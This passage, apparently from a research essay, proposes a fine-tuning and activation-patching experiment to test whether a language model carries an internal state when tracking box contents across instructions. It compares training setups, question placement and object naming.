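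The box experiments combine ordinary training, named objects and a final question, so they can't show which of these leads to late retrieval. A better experiment would start with one deep language model and short stories whose instructions are fewer than its layers. Researchers would fine-tune copies of it that differ in three ways:

- The model has to give the contents of all the boxes after every instruction, or only answer one question.
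- The question comes before the story or after it.
- The instructions name the objects, or say only "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2."

To test each copy, they would write pairs of stories that begin differently but continue with the same instructions. After the third instruction, they would replace the vectors at its tokens in one story with those from the other, and block later tokens from attending to anything before that instruction. Two more instructions would follow, then the question, unless it had come earlier. If the model carries a state, its answer should fit the story that supplied the vectors, updated for the last two instructions. They could then replace the vectors at more of the preceding tokens to see how widely the state is spread. As a control, they would use vectors from a story that reached the same contents through different steps, which should leave the answer unchanged.

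If training is the main cause, the copies that report every box should carry a state no matter where the question appears. If timing matters more, an early question should make a model track the box the question is about. If wording is the cause, carried state should appear mainly when the instructions don't name the objects.

Nobody appears to have published this full comparison. Beckmann and colleagues inserted a different location and read out the next location, but only in taxi networks and only one turn ahead. Oh and Demberg used swaps that don't name the objects, but they always put the question last.
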